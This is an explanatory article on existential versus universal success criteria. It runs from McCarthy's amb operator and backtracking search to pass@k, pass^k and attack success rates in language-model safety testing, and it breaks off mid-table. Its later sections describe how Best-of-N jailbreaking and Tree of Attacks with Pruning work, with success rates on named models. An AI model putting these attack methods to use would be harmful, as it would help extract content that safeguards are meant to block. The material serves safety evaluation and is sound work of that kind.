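# Existential and universal success criteria: best-of-n jailbreaking and safety evaluation over all runs

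## Background: succeeding on some run and being acceptable on every run

A nondeterministic program can behave in more than one way on the same input. Each complete execution, from input to output, is called a run. The program meets an existential criterion if at least one run has a given property, and a universal criterion if every run has it. Both ideas come from the theory of programming, but they now also apply to the safety evaluation of large language models. These models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce many different answers. A developer wants every answer to be acceptable, but someone trying to misuse the model needs only one unacceptable answer.

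### Choices, tests and backtracking

A nondeterministic program contains points where execution may continue in several ways and the program text does not specify which. John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp, described an operator for writing such points, called amb (for "ambiguous"), in 1961 and published it in 1963. CodeProject's *A C# Implementation of McCarthy's Ambiguity Operator* (2021) explains that amb(x, y) may return either x or y if both have values, and returns the one that has a value if only one does. McCarthy's example was a function less(n) that chooses between n − 1 and less(n − 1), so its possible values are all the non-negative integers below n. For example, less(3) may return 2, 1 or 0. The definition does not include any step for checking the value afterwards or going back for a better one.

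Robert Floyd's *Nondeterministic algorithms* (1967) gave rules for turning a program that contains choices into an ordinary program that searches for choices that work. HOPL, an online history of programming languages, reproduces a 1974 account of these rules by J. Cohen and Eileen Carton in its entry *FORTRAN-based non-deterministic language*. In Floyd's notation, the command CHOICE picks a number from a range, FAILURE marks a dead end, and SUCCESS reports a result.

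The standard example is the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The program goes through the columns in order, chooses a row from 1 to 8 for each, and fails if the new queen shares a row or diagonal with an earlier one. The programmer writes only the choices and the test, and the translation adds the search. On failure, the translated program runs in reverse. It saved each variable's old value before overwriting it, so it can restore those values, remove the last queen, return to the previous choice and try the next row. If it tries rows from 8 down, the first solution it finds is 8, 4, 1, 3, 6, 2, 7, 5. Only 92 of the 8⁸ = 16,777,216 ways to pick one row per column solve the puzzle.

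To the programmer, this looks like foresight. Graham's *On Lisp* (1993) explains Floyd-style choice in terms of the possible futures of a computation. The operator "choose" returns only an option from which some future avoids failure. Suppose a program chooses between 1 and 2, fails if the number is odd, and otherwise returns it. This program always returns 2, even though the test comes after the choice. Graham adds that an implementation can only simulate this foresight, by going back whenever a choice leads to failure.

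### A search traced by hand

Source Academy's *Variations on a Scheme*, part of an adapted edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, introduces amb with a program small enough to follow on paper. The task is to take one number from each of two lists so that their sum is prime. In plain words the program reads:

```
choose a from 1, 3, 5, 8
choose b from 20, 35, 110
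require that a + b is prime
return the pair (a, b)
```

The line beginning "require" can be implemented using amb itself. An amb with no options fails, so "require" can call an empty amb whenever its condition is false. According to Source Academy, the interpreter responds to a failure by returning to the most recent choice point and taking the next option there. If that point has no options left, the interpreter goes back to the one before it. This is depth-first search, or chronological backtracking.

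| Run | a | b | a + b | Prime? | What the interpreter does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 21 | No (3 × 7) | Returns to the choice of b |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 36 | No | Returns to the choice of b |
| 3 | 1 | 110 | 111 | No (3 × 37) | Finds no options left for b and returns to the choice of a |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 23 | Yes | Reports the pair (3, 20) |

If the user asks for more answers, the interpreter goes back to the choice of b, as if the success had been a failure. It then finds 3 + 110 = 113 and 8 + 35 = 43 before running out of options. Of the twelve possible runs, three succeed and nine fail. By then the interpreter has tried every combination, so the user also knows that there is no fourth answer.

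That knowledge depends on the choices being finite. One of the textbook's exercises is to find whole numbers i, j and k with i² + j² = k², with no upper limit on any of them. A depth-first search that starts at i = 1 and j = 1 will try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, since no whole number squared equals 2, so it never reaches the successful run that chooses 3, 4 and 5.

### Angelic and demonic choice

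Whether the program above counts as correct, given its twelve possible runs, depends on how its choices are made. Computer scientists distinguish two cases. Under angelic nondeterminism, an imaginary angel makes every choice as well as possible, so a program is correct if at least one run is. Under demonic nondeterminism, an imaginary demon makes every choice as badly as possible, so a program is correct only if every run is. The prime-sum program is correct in the angelic case because 3 + 20 = 23 is prime, but incorrect in the demonic case because 1 + 20 = 21 is not.

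*The Angels and Demons of Nondeterminism* (2025), an issue of the software newsletter Computer Things, points out that people who verify systems mathematically mostly prefer the demonic reading, since a single bad path is a bug. For example, when a program runs several processes at once, they may interleave in many orders, and the programmer has to get the right result from all of them. The angelic reading suits questions about what is possible, such as whether a player can reach a game's secret level or whether an operator can always shut a computer down.

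The same program can mix the two. Barman, Bodík and colleagues (2010), in *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism*, use an angelic "choose" operator to stand in for code that the programmer has not yet written. They define a program as correct if, for every input, there are choices that let it finish without violating any of its checks. The condition on inputs is demonic because it must hold even for the worst input, while the condition on choices is angelic because one successful set is enough. Since "for every input" comes before "there are choices", the choices can depend on the input.

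A safety requirement on a language model is stricter than a requirement to succeed on some run. In its strictest form, every run on every input must be acceptable, so one favorable run is not enough. A single unacceptable run on any input violates the requirement, and a user who can choose the input and draw as many runs as they like can search for a violation.

The step from the requirement to its negation is the duality between the two readings. In symbols, for a fixed input,

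not (for all runs r, r is acceptable) = there is a run r such that r is not acceptable.

A demonic test that every run is acceptable is therefore equivalent to an angelic search for an unacceptable run, with the answer reversed. An evaluator can build this search from the same parts as the prime-sum program, leaving the choices unchanged and making the test look for the unacceptable property. The search succeeds if it finds a run on which the system fails its safety requirement.

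Not everyone uses the labels this way, particularly for backtracking, and the difficulty arises with computations that never end. One example is a choice between the number 5 and an endless loop. In *Divergence-Least Semantics Of amb Is Hoare*, Lassen, Levy and Panangaden describe McCarthy's amb as running both sides in fair alternation and returning whichever answer arrives first, so the result is always 5. They contrast it with "erratic" choice, which commits to one side and may hang. A depth-first interpreter returns 5 if 5 comes first in the program text and hangs if the loop comes first.

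Sitaram, in *Teach Yourself Scheme in Fixnum Days*, calls amb an angelic operator and implements it with this kind of depth-first backtracking. Broy and Wirsing, in *On the Algebraic Specification of Nondeterministic Programming Languages*, call backtracking "demonic" instead. Under their axioms, a backtracking program has a result only if none of its branches can run forever. They keep "angelic" for a version in which a result counts whatever the other branches do. "Existential" and "universal" name the quantifier directly, but when a paper uses "angelic" or "demonic", it is safer to check its definition for the quantifier.

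### What one run can prove

Because of this duality, a single run can prove an existential claim or refute a universal one. Such a run is called a witness. The pair (3, 20) is a witness that some sum is prime, and the pair (1, 20) is a witness against the claim that all the sums are. Anyone can check either witness with one addition, without further runs. But proving that every run has a property, or that none does, requires accounting for all the runs.

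The gap between the two jobs widens quickly with the number of choices. Satisfiability is the problem of determining whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula with n true-or-false variables true. Computer Things uses it to illustrate angelic choice, which lets a program guess a value for each variable and evaluate the formula only once. A person given a satisfying assignment can confirm it, also with one evaluation. Showing by enumeration that no assignment works takes 2ⁿ evaluations, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 variables.

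A claim about all runs can also be proved without enumerating them. Suppose someone claims that every sum in the prime-sum program exceeds 20. The smallest numbers in the two lists are 1 and 20, so the smallest possible sum is 21, and the claim holds for all twelve pairs. This kind of argument requires knowing something about the structure of the runs. Such structure is far harder to find for free text, where "acceptable" has no arithmetic definition and the text is produced by a neural network with billions of parameters.

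### Random choice

Nondeterminism in this sense does not involve randomness, though the word can suggest it. In the entry *nondeterministic algorithm* in a dictionary of algorithms, Black (2020) explicitly excludes randomness and says that the conceptual algorithm always takes the right step. One could get the same effect by starting a new process for every option at every choice point and returning the first success. Neither angelic nor demonic nondeterminism assigns weights to the options, so a run that would occur once in a billion attempts counts as much as one that would occur in half of them.

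A random program does have weights. If the prime-sum program picked both of its numbers uniformly at random, it would succeed on a quarter of its runs. That figure is not the answer to the existential question (yes, some run succeeds) or the universal one (no, some runs fail), and it can't be worked out from those answers. Computer Things likewise places ratios and probabilities "beyond the reach of heaven or hell".

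One way to search is to run the interpreter repeatedly with random choices until a run succeeds. Source Academy considers this method but recommends systematic search instead. The random method works fairly well for finding a prime sum, where the chance that ten independent runs all fail is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 percent. It does worse on the eight queens problem, where a random choice of rows succeeds about once in 182,000 tries. Systematic search for a prime sum stops after twelve runs, when it has tried every pair. Random runs repeat pairs, so it takes about 37 runs on average to cover all twelve, and someone who did not know in advance that there were twelve could not tell when every pair had come up.

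### How a language model produces many runs

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text generated so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and appends it to the text. This process repeats until a stop token or a length limit ends the response. Each draw is a choice point with options weighted by probability, and one sampled response is one run. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, a run is a whole episode and also depends on what the tools return.

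Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draws are. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the usual rule gives it the probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by a small T stretches the differences between scores, and dividing by a large T shrinks them. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the rule gives the following.

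| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention that setting means always taking the most probable token. In principle the model then has a single run for each prompt, but a hosted model may still vary a little. Rounding errors depend on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Every later token may then change too.

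At temperature zero, a model gives its most probable response every time, even if that response is harmful, so the setting does not guarantee safety. It does not guarantee a clean test either, because if the most probable response is a refusal, the test shows none of the other responses the model might have given. A test at zero examines only one run per prompt, so it gives little information about what users will see if the deployed model samples at temperature 1.

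With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of 200 tokens, so nobody can work through every run as the interpreter worked through the twelve pairs. The probability of any one run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The per-attempt failure probability, p, is the chance that one run on a given request is unacceptable, and it equals the sum of these products over all the unacceptable responses. An evaluator cannot compute that sum but can estimate it by sampling runs.

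The formula for temperature also creates a difficulty for the universal criterion. An exponential is never zero, so at any temperature above zero every token has some chance of being drawn at every step. Every sequence of tokens therefore has some chance of appearing, including every harmful text short enough to fit in a response. We can conclude without testing that such a model fails the universal criterion if it is taken literally to mean that no possible run is unacceptable. Many services discard the least probable tokens before drawing, which removes many runs, but they select those tokens by probability rather than content. A useful safety requirement therefore has to specify how often unacceptable runs may occur, or within how many attempts. Evaluators already count this way when they report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that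 all k do.

### Jailbreaks

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building weapons. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. This definition is existential because the model only has to produce the content once, even if it refused the same input ninety-nine times before.

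An attacker who can send a request repeatedly and recognize a harmful answer does by hand the search that Floyd's interpreter does automatically, but starts over after each refusal instead of returning to the last choice point. Even if p is small, the attacker needs only enough time and money to keep trying. Best-of-N jailbreaking also alters the request at random between attempts, which widens the set of runs the attacker can reach.

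## Deciding what counts as passing

If a developer says that a model refuses requests for help building weapons, this could mean that the model refused each request on a list once, or that nobody will ever get help no matter how many times they ask. A model can easily meet the first standard and fail the second, so an evaluator has to choose a criterion and write it down before running any tests.

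### Writing the criterion in full

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. They break its definition into four parts: what makes a response harmful, which requests the result should represent, what conditions the attacker works under, and how to combine many attempts at one request into a single success or failure.

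Despite its name, an attack success rate (ASR) normally counts requests, not attacks. If a tester sends each of 50 requests 100 times and gets exactly one harmful answer to each of 25 of them, only 25 of the 5,000 responses (0.5 percent) are harmful, but the ASR is 50 percent. To show the number of attempts, evaluators write ASR@N for the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

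With all its parts filled in, a criterion for a refusal test might read as follows:

*For every one of 200 listed requests, in its original wording and in each of 20 fixed rewordings, a member of the public who draws 100 responses at temperature 1 gets no response that the judge labels harmful.*

The judge is the person or program that labels each response acceptable or harmful. The criterion covers 200 × 21 × 100 = 420,000 runs, and changing any of these numbers gives a different test. The response must be acceptable for every request, every wording and every sample. Because all three quantifiers are universal, their order does not matter.

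The order of "every" and "some" matters when a criterion uses both. Imagine three requests and three rewordings, where the first rewording works only on the first request, the second only on the second, and the third only on the third. Then "for every request, some rewording works" is true, but "some rewording works for every request" is false. The first statement means that an attacker can get an answer to any of the requests after some searching. The second would mean that one person could publish a single wording for everyone to copy, although the developer would also have only one wording to block.

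The position of a probability matters in the same way. "Each response is acceptable with probability 99 percent" is a much weaker claim than "with probability 99 percent, all 90 responses are acceptable", although the two sound similar.

A criterion may also range over users, because an answer that is harmless to one person can hurt another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) includes a seven-point scale for how likely an answer is to harm a particular user. Advice to take on major debt gets the top score of 7 if the user has no income, though someone with a large, steady salary might follow it safely. The judge therefore needs to know about the user as well as the response. Users also affect the count of attempts, since a limit of 10 attempts per account still allows 1,000 to someone with 100 accounts.

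### From one run to N runs

For a single request, the effect of repetition follows from one line of probability. Let p be the per-attempt failure probability for this request, and suppose that each attempt starts afresh, so that earlier results do not change the chances of later ones. One run is acceptable with probability 1 − p, two runs are both acceptable with probability (1 − p)², and

P(all N runs are acceptable) = (1 − p)ᴺ.

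An attacker succeeds unless all N runs are acceptable, so for this request

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 90 | 8.6% | 59.5% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |

If each of N attempts succeeds with probability p, the attacker's chance of at least one success is close to N times p while that product is small, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance. When N reaches 1/p, the chance is about 63 percent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that with 90 attempts at 1 percent each, an attack can look sixty times as successful although no single attempt has become more effective.

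They also measured the effect of repetition on a real model by sending 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. With one response per request, their automated judge found no harmful responses, which is a perfect safety score. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one harmful response for half of the requests. In a manual inspection they describe as informal, the figure was about 42 percent.

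The number of attempts can also decide which of two attacks looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack had an ASR of 89 percent and another 31 percent. The first attack drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one scored most harmful, while the second drew a single response. As they point out, an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison does not show which attack works better per attempt.

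Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one does better may depend on that number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly alters the text of a request, did worse than the other attack with one attempt but better with fifteen. This reversal is possible only because p differs from one request to the next.

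The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p is fixed. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the request breaks both assumptions. The chance that every run is acceptable is still a product, but each factor must be the chance that a run is acceptable given that all earlier runs were. These factors may fall from one attempt to the next, in which case the formula underestimates the risk.

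### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

People who measure what models can do, rather than what they refuse to do, use the same arithmetic. *PythonSaga* (2024) traces the measure pass@k to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues on generating code. A model writes k programs for a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one of them passes all the tests. This suits programming because a user can run the tests and throw away the failures. If each run succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then

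pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A customer whose flight an agent has just canceled by mistake can't throw away the failure. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs of a task succeed:

pass^k = sᵏ.

If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of runs, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1⁸ = 0.99999999, but its chance of succeeding on all eight (pass^8) is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. For a single request, ASR@N is pass@N with a harmful response counted as success. The chance that all N responses are acceptable is pass^N with an acceptable response counted as success.

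τ-bench, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. An agent talks to a customer played by a second language model, and reads and changes records in a database. The customer's wording varies between runs, but the instructions allow only one correct outcome. A program checks whether the database ended up in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61 percent of single runs in the shop, but its pass^8 was only about 25 percent. Even that figure may be too high because, as Yao and colleagues note, an agent can pass the check after breaking the shop's rules, for example by returning an item without first asking the customer to confirm.

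To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least k, and counts the c successes. The estimates for one task are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The second formula gives the share of those picks that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, for example, there are 45 ways to pick eight runs, and 9 of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20 percent. With ten successes it would be 100 percent, and with eight it would be 2 percent. For the agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, these estimates average out to the correct 43 percent, but any one of them can be far off.

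*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the measured success rate straight into the formula for independent runs consistently underestimates pass@k. A safety evaluator who calculated ASR@N this way would therefore understate the risk on average.

The two measures can differ widely on real tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks every time, 35 on only some runs, and 83 never. It succeeded on 20 percent of the 1,024 runs, but it solved 35 percent of the tasks at least once and 8 percent every time.

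Much stronger models have the same problem, to a smaller degree, on much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100 percent when a family counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in four tries. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants, they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

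Some of this drop is compounding, since four independent tries at 97 percent would all succeed only 88.5 percent of the time. The test is also harder than an ordinary set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 86 percent does not measure how often these models fail on everyday requests, but it does show that a model can score near-perfectly on single tries and still regularly fail at simple tasks.

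### Matching the criterion to the question

None of these measures is the correct one in general, because they answer different questions.

| Question | Condition | What a single run can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have this ability? | At least one run succeeds | One success shows that it does |
| Can people rely on this ability? | Every run succeeds | One failure shows that they can't, if they need perfection |
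| Can we rule out a dangerous ability? | No run succeeds | One success shows that we can't |

The first question is the easiest to answer because it takes only one example. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, often aims only to find such an example. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use as a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their requirements for measurement.

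Pass^k is the right measure when people need to rely on a system, and k should reflect how many times they will depend on the result before anyone checks it. If a person reviews every output and can easily ask for another, pass@k may describe the product better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because errors can accumulate over its long conversations.

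Ruling out a dangerous ability is harder, because the evaluator has to search for a success and fail to find one. More attempts make the search more thorough, but the number of attempts varies between tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that AI developers reported pass@12 for hacking challenges and pass@5 for long questions on virology, but often only pass@1 for tests of whether a model could improve itself. By the identity above, an ability that shows up in 10 percent of runs has a 72 percent chance of appearing at least once in twelve runs, compared with 10 percent in a single run.

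The report also lists multiple-choice questions on biological risk scored by "consensus@32", which takes the model's most common answer over 32 tries. This would hide an ability that appears in a quarter of runs, but pass@32 would be useless here. A model guessing at random among four options would hit the right one within 32 tries 99.99 percent of the time. An existential criterion makes sense only if the person drawing the samples can recognize a success, and a user who did not already know the answer could not tell which guess was correct.

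Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so safety tests of such a model need to cover retrained versions as well as repeated runs of the original. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high biological risk. This is good evidence about what one well-equipped team could achieve, though another team might find a better method.

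One success does not always amount to a dangerous ability, either. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and counts reliability among the factors that make the danger significant. If a harmful project has eight steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, an attacker who can check each step and try again will almost certainly finish. An attacker who learns only at the end whether everything worked has a 43 percent chance of succeeding on the first try, and may not get a second. Pass@k is therefore the right measure in the first case and pass^k in the second, even though the per-step success rate is the same.

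### Must a safety evaluation cover all runs?

These distinctions help in judging the common claim that a safety evaluation must quantify over all runs because one bad run is enough to do harm. This claim applies the demonic reading of nondeterminism to language models, and there are two serious objections to it.

No ordinary language model could pass if every possible run had to be safe, since plain sampling above temperature zero gives every text some probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, attribute this to training. The penalty for a word that appears in the training text is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave it, and this grows without limit as P approaches zero. A model therefore does better in training if it keeps a little probability on every word.

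Training a model to refuse does not necessarily change this. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes many such methods as reweighting, which makes undesirable outputs less likely but leaves them possible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and Wies, 2023) proves, within the assumptions of its framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behavior, some prompts can trigger it, with a probability that increases with prompt length.

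Discarding unlikely words before sampling rules out some texts. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 with both methods, using limits of 40 words and 90 percent, and still found harmful responses to half of the requests within 100 tries.

The objection succeeds against the literal criterion. If a model that fails once in a hundred runs and a model that fails once in 10²⁰ runs both get the verdict "fail", the verdict is no help in choosing between them. But the criterion can be repaired by adding an attempt budget N, the number of runs that an attacker or a whole deployment is assumed to make, and a tolerance δ:

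for every request in the stated set, P(at least one unacceptable run in N) ≤ δ.

For independent runs, this means that 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ must be at most δ, and solving for p gives

p ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), which is about δ/N when δ is small.

| Attempt budget | Largest p that keeps the chance of any failure at 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | About 1 in 100 million |

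The limit of δ/N per attempt works even if the attempts aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of N attempts has at most a δ/N chance of success, including those the attacker improves along the way, then the chance that at least one succeeds is at most δ.

The repaired criterion still quantifies over all N runs, and it still treats one failure among them as a failure of the whole. It gives up only the demand for certainty. The hard part is choosing N and the requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They distinguish three measures of risk for a set of n queries with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

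- the worst-query risk, which is the largest of these probabilities
- the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold
- the aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once.

The three measures can give completely different results. Suppose every query has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. The worst-query risk is tiny, and the behavior frequency is zero at any threshold above that level. A test with 1,000 queries has only a 1 percent chance of finding a failure. Over a million queries, though, we should expect about ten failures, and the aggregate risk is 99.995 percent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can turn unlikely events into eventual certainties.

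Aggregate risk is the right measure for a large population of ordinary users. It is less suitable for a determined attacker, who looks for the request with the highest p and repeats it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give this as a reason to care about very rare failures, since inputs that almost never occur in normal use can become common when someone chooses them on purpose. For attackers, the criterion should therefore apply to every request they could make, not to an average over requests. Wu and Hilton also note that random sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, so stating a strict tolerance is much easier than confirming that a model meets it.

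The other objection is that the worst run is often the wrong thing to measure. Suppose one chatbot is rude in 1 of every 1,000 answers and another in 1 of every 100. Over a million answers, both are practically certain to be rude at least once, so a criterion that allows no failures treats them as equal. But the first is clearly better, because we should expect about 1,000 rude answers from it and 10,000 from the second. For minor harms that add up, the useful measure is the expected total harm, which is the number of runs times the chance of failure times the average harm per failure.

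The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades responses on four levels, from negligible to high, by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Its training method reduced the share of high-severity failures on malicious requests, while the share of low-severity ones rose correspondingly. Counting failures without regard to severity would miss much of this improvement.

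Training a model to meet a worst-case standard can also make it less useful. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) observe that methods for making bad outputs rarer typically worsen a model's average performance. Their method improves this tradeoff. For a harm as small as rudeness, even a modest loss of usefulness could outweigh the benefit of removing the last few cases.

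This objection limits the claim but does not defeat it. An expected total treats the first and second failures as equally bad, which is reasonable for rude answers but much less so for working instructions for a weapon. The attacker can keep the first set of instructions and share it with others, so most of the damage is done by the first failure. The tolerance-and-budget criterion is better for such harms, and for irreversible actions by an agent, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records.

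In practice, the two approaches conflict less than they seem to. When failures are rare enough that N times p is well below 1, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are almost equal. At p = 1 in 100 million and N = 1 million, both are about 1 percent. The two figures diverge only when several failures are likely, and then a developer should not release the model under either criterion if the harm is severe. An evaluator can therefore set a strict limit on the chance of any severe failure and another limit on the expected number of minor ones, and apply both to the same runs.

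## Running a repeated-sampling attack as a test

To check a limit such as "at most a 1 percent chance of a harmful answer in 10,000 attempts", an evaluator has to run each request many times. The simplest way is to resend the same words. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also changes the request at random before each attempt. Several research groups have since used it to measure how well models withstand repeated attempts.

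### The procedure

For each request on a list, the tester:

1. alters the request at random, keeping it readable
2. sends the altered request to the model and draws one response
3. has the judge label the response
4. stops if the response is harmful, and otherwise returns to the original request and tries again, up to N attempts.

The alterations are superficial. They change details such as spelling and capitalization in written requests, the look of the words in images, and the sound of the speech in recordings. The tester needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities, so the method works on any model the public can query.

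Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They set N to 10,000 and the temperature to 1, which allowed up to 1.59 million responses per model. GPT-4o labeled the responses, and the researchers reviewed every flagged response by hand. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer for three of the models.

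| Attempts per request | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 41% | 11% |
| 500 | 66% | 57% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 63% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 78% | 50% |

These results are for models from 2024, but they still show how much a single try can miss. When the researchers sent each of 159 requests once, without alterations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one (0.6 percent) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. A tester who stopped there would have reported near-perfect safety for both.

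The method also worked with images and speech. With 7,200 altered images per request, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 56 percent of the requests, compared with 87 percent for the same number of altered texts. Four models that accept speech gave harmful answers to 59 to 87 percent of requests. A version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, a form of training meant to interrupt harmful output as it begins, gave harmful answers to 52 percent of the written requests. The later conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* adds that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

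A tester often has reason to continue after the first harmful answer, although an attacker does not. Suppose that a request has a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt, and that the tester stops at the first one, on attempt n, and estimates the chance as 1/n. The estimate averages about 26 percent, because tests that end early give estimates that are far too high. The number n is also very noisy. Hughes and colleagues found that repeated tests of GPT-4o-mini ranked the requests by difficulty in a similar order, but the number of attempts needed for a single request often varied by several orders of magnitude between tests.

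In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew 100 responses to each of 100 requests in every condition, whatever the early responses contained. When an attack succeeds early, this takes more runs than stopping at the first success, but it gives the tester a count of successes out of a fixed number of runs, which the usual estimates of pass@k and pass^k require.

### Random search and tree search

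Best-of-N jailbreaking is an existential search, and its parts match those of a nondeterministic program. The judge serves as the program's test, and the random alteration and the model's sampler make the choices. Floyd's translated programs backtrack after a failure, but best-of-N discards the whole response, even if the model began to comply and refused only in the last sentence. Other methods do search through a model's token choices.

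Failures also have no effect on later attempts. The method may repeat an alteration and doesn't detect when it has run out of options, so it resembles the random search for a prime sum rather than the systematic one. There may be little to learn from these failures anyway. Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns that distinguished successful alterations from unsuccessful ones, and found no significant relationship between the alterations and the content of the requests.

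This lack of memory makes best-of-N an inefficient search but makes its results easy to interpret. Every attempt on a request draws its alteration and response in the same way, regardless of earlier attempts. The attempts are therefore independent and share one failure probability p, averaged over all the alterations, so ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for that request. The formula stops applying if the service changes during the test or reacts to the attempts, for example by suspending the account.

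An attack that learns from its failures has no such formula. A well-known example is Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built from two language models in addition to the target. One is the attacker, which writes prompts, and the other is the evaluator, which assesses them. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes several new versions of each prompt it is working on, drawing on the record of earlier attempts.
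2. The evaluator discards versions that no longer ask for the same information.
3. The target answers the remaining versions, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If no answer scores 10, the method keeps the prompts with the highest scores and discards the others.

In tests on 50 harmful requests, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo on 84 percent, with an average of 22.5 queries to the target. When the attacker could write only one new version per prompt, success fell to 48 percent, even though this variant sent more queries (33.1). When TAP kept the branching but stopped discarding off-topic versions, it succeeded on 72 percent with 55.4 queries. Branching thus raised the success rate considerably, while discarding off-topic versions mainly reduced the number of queries.

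| | Backtracking interpreter | Best-of-N | Tree of Attacks with Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
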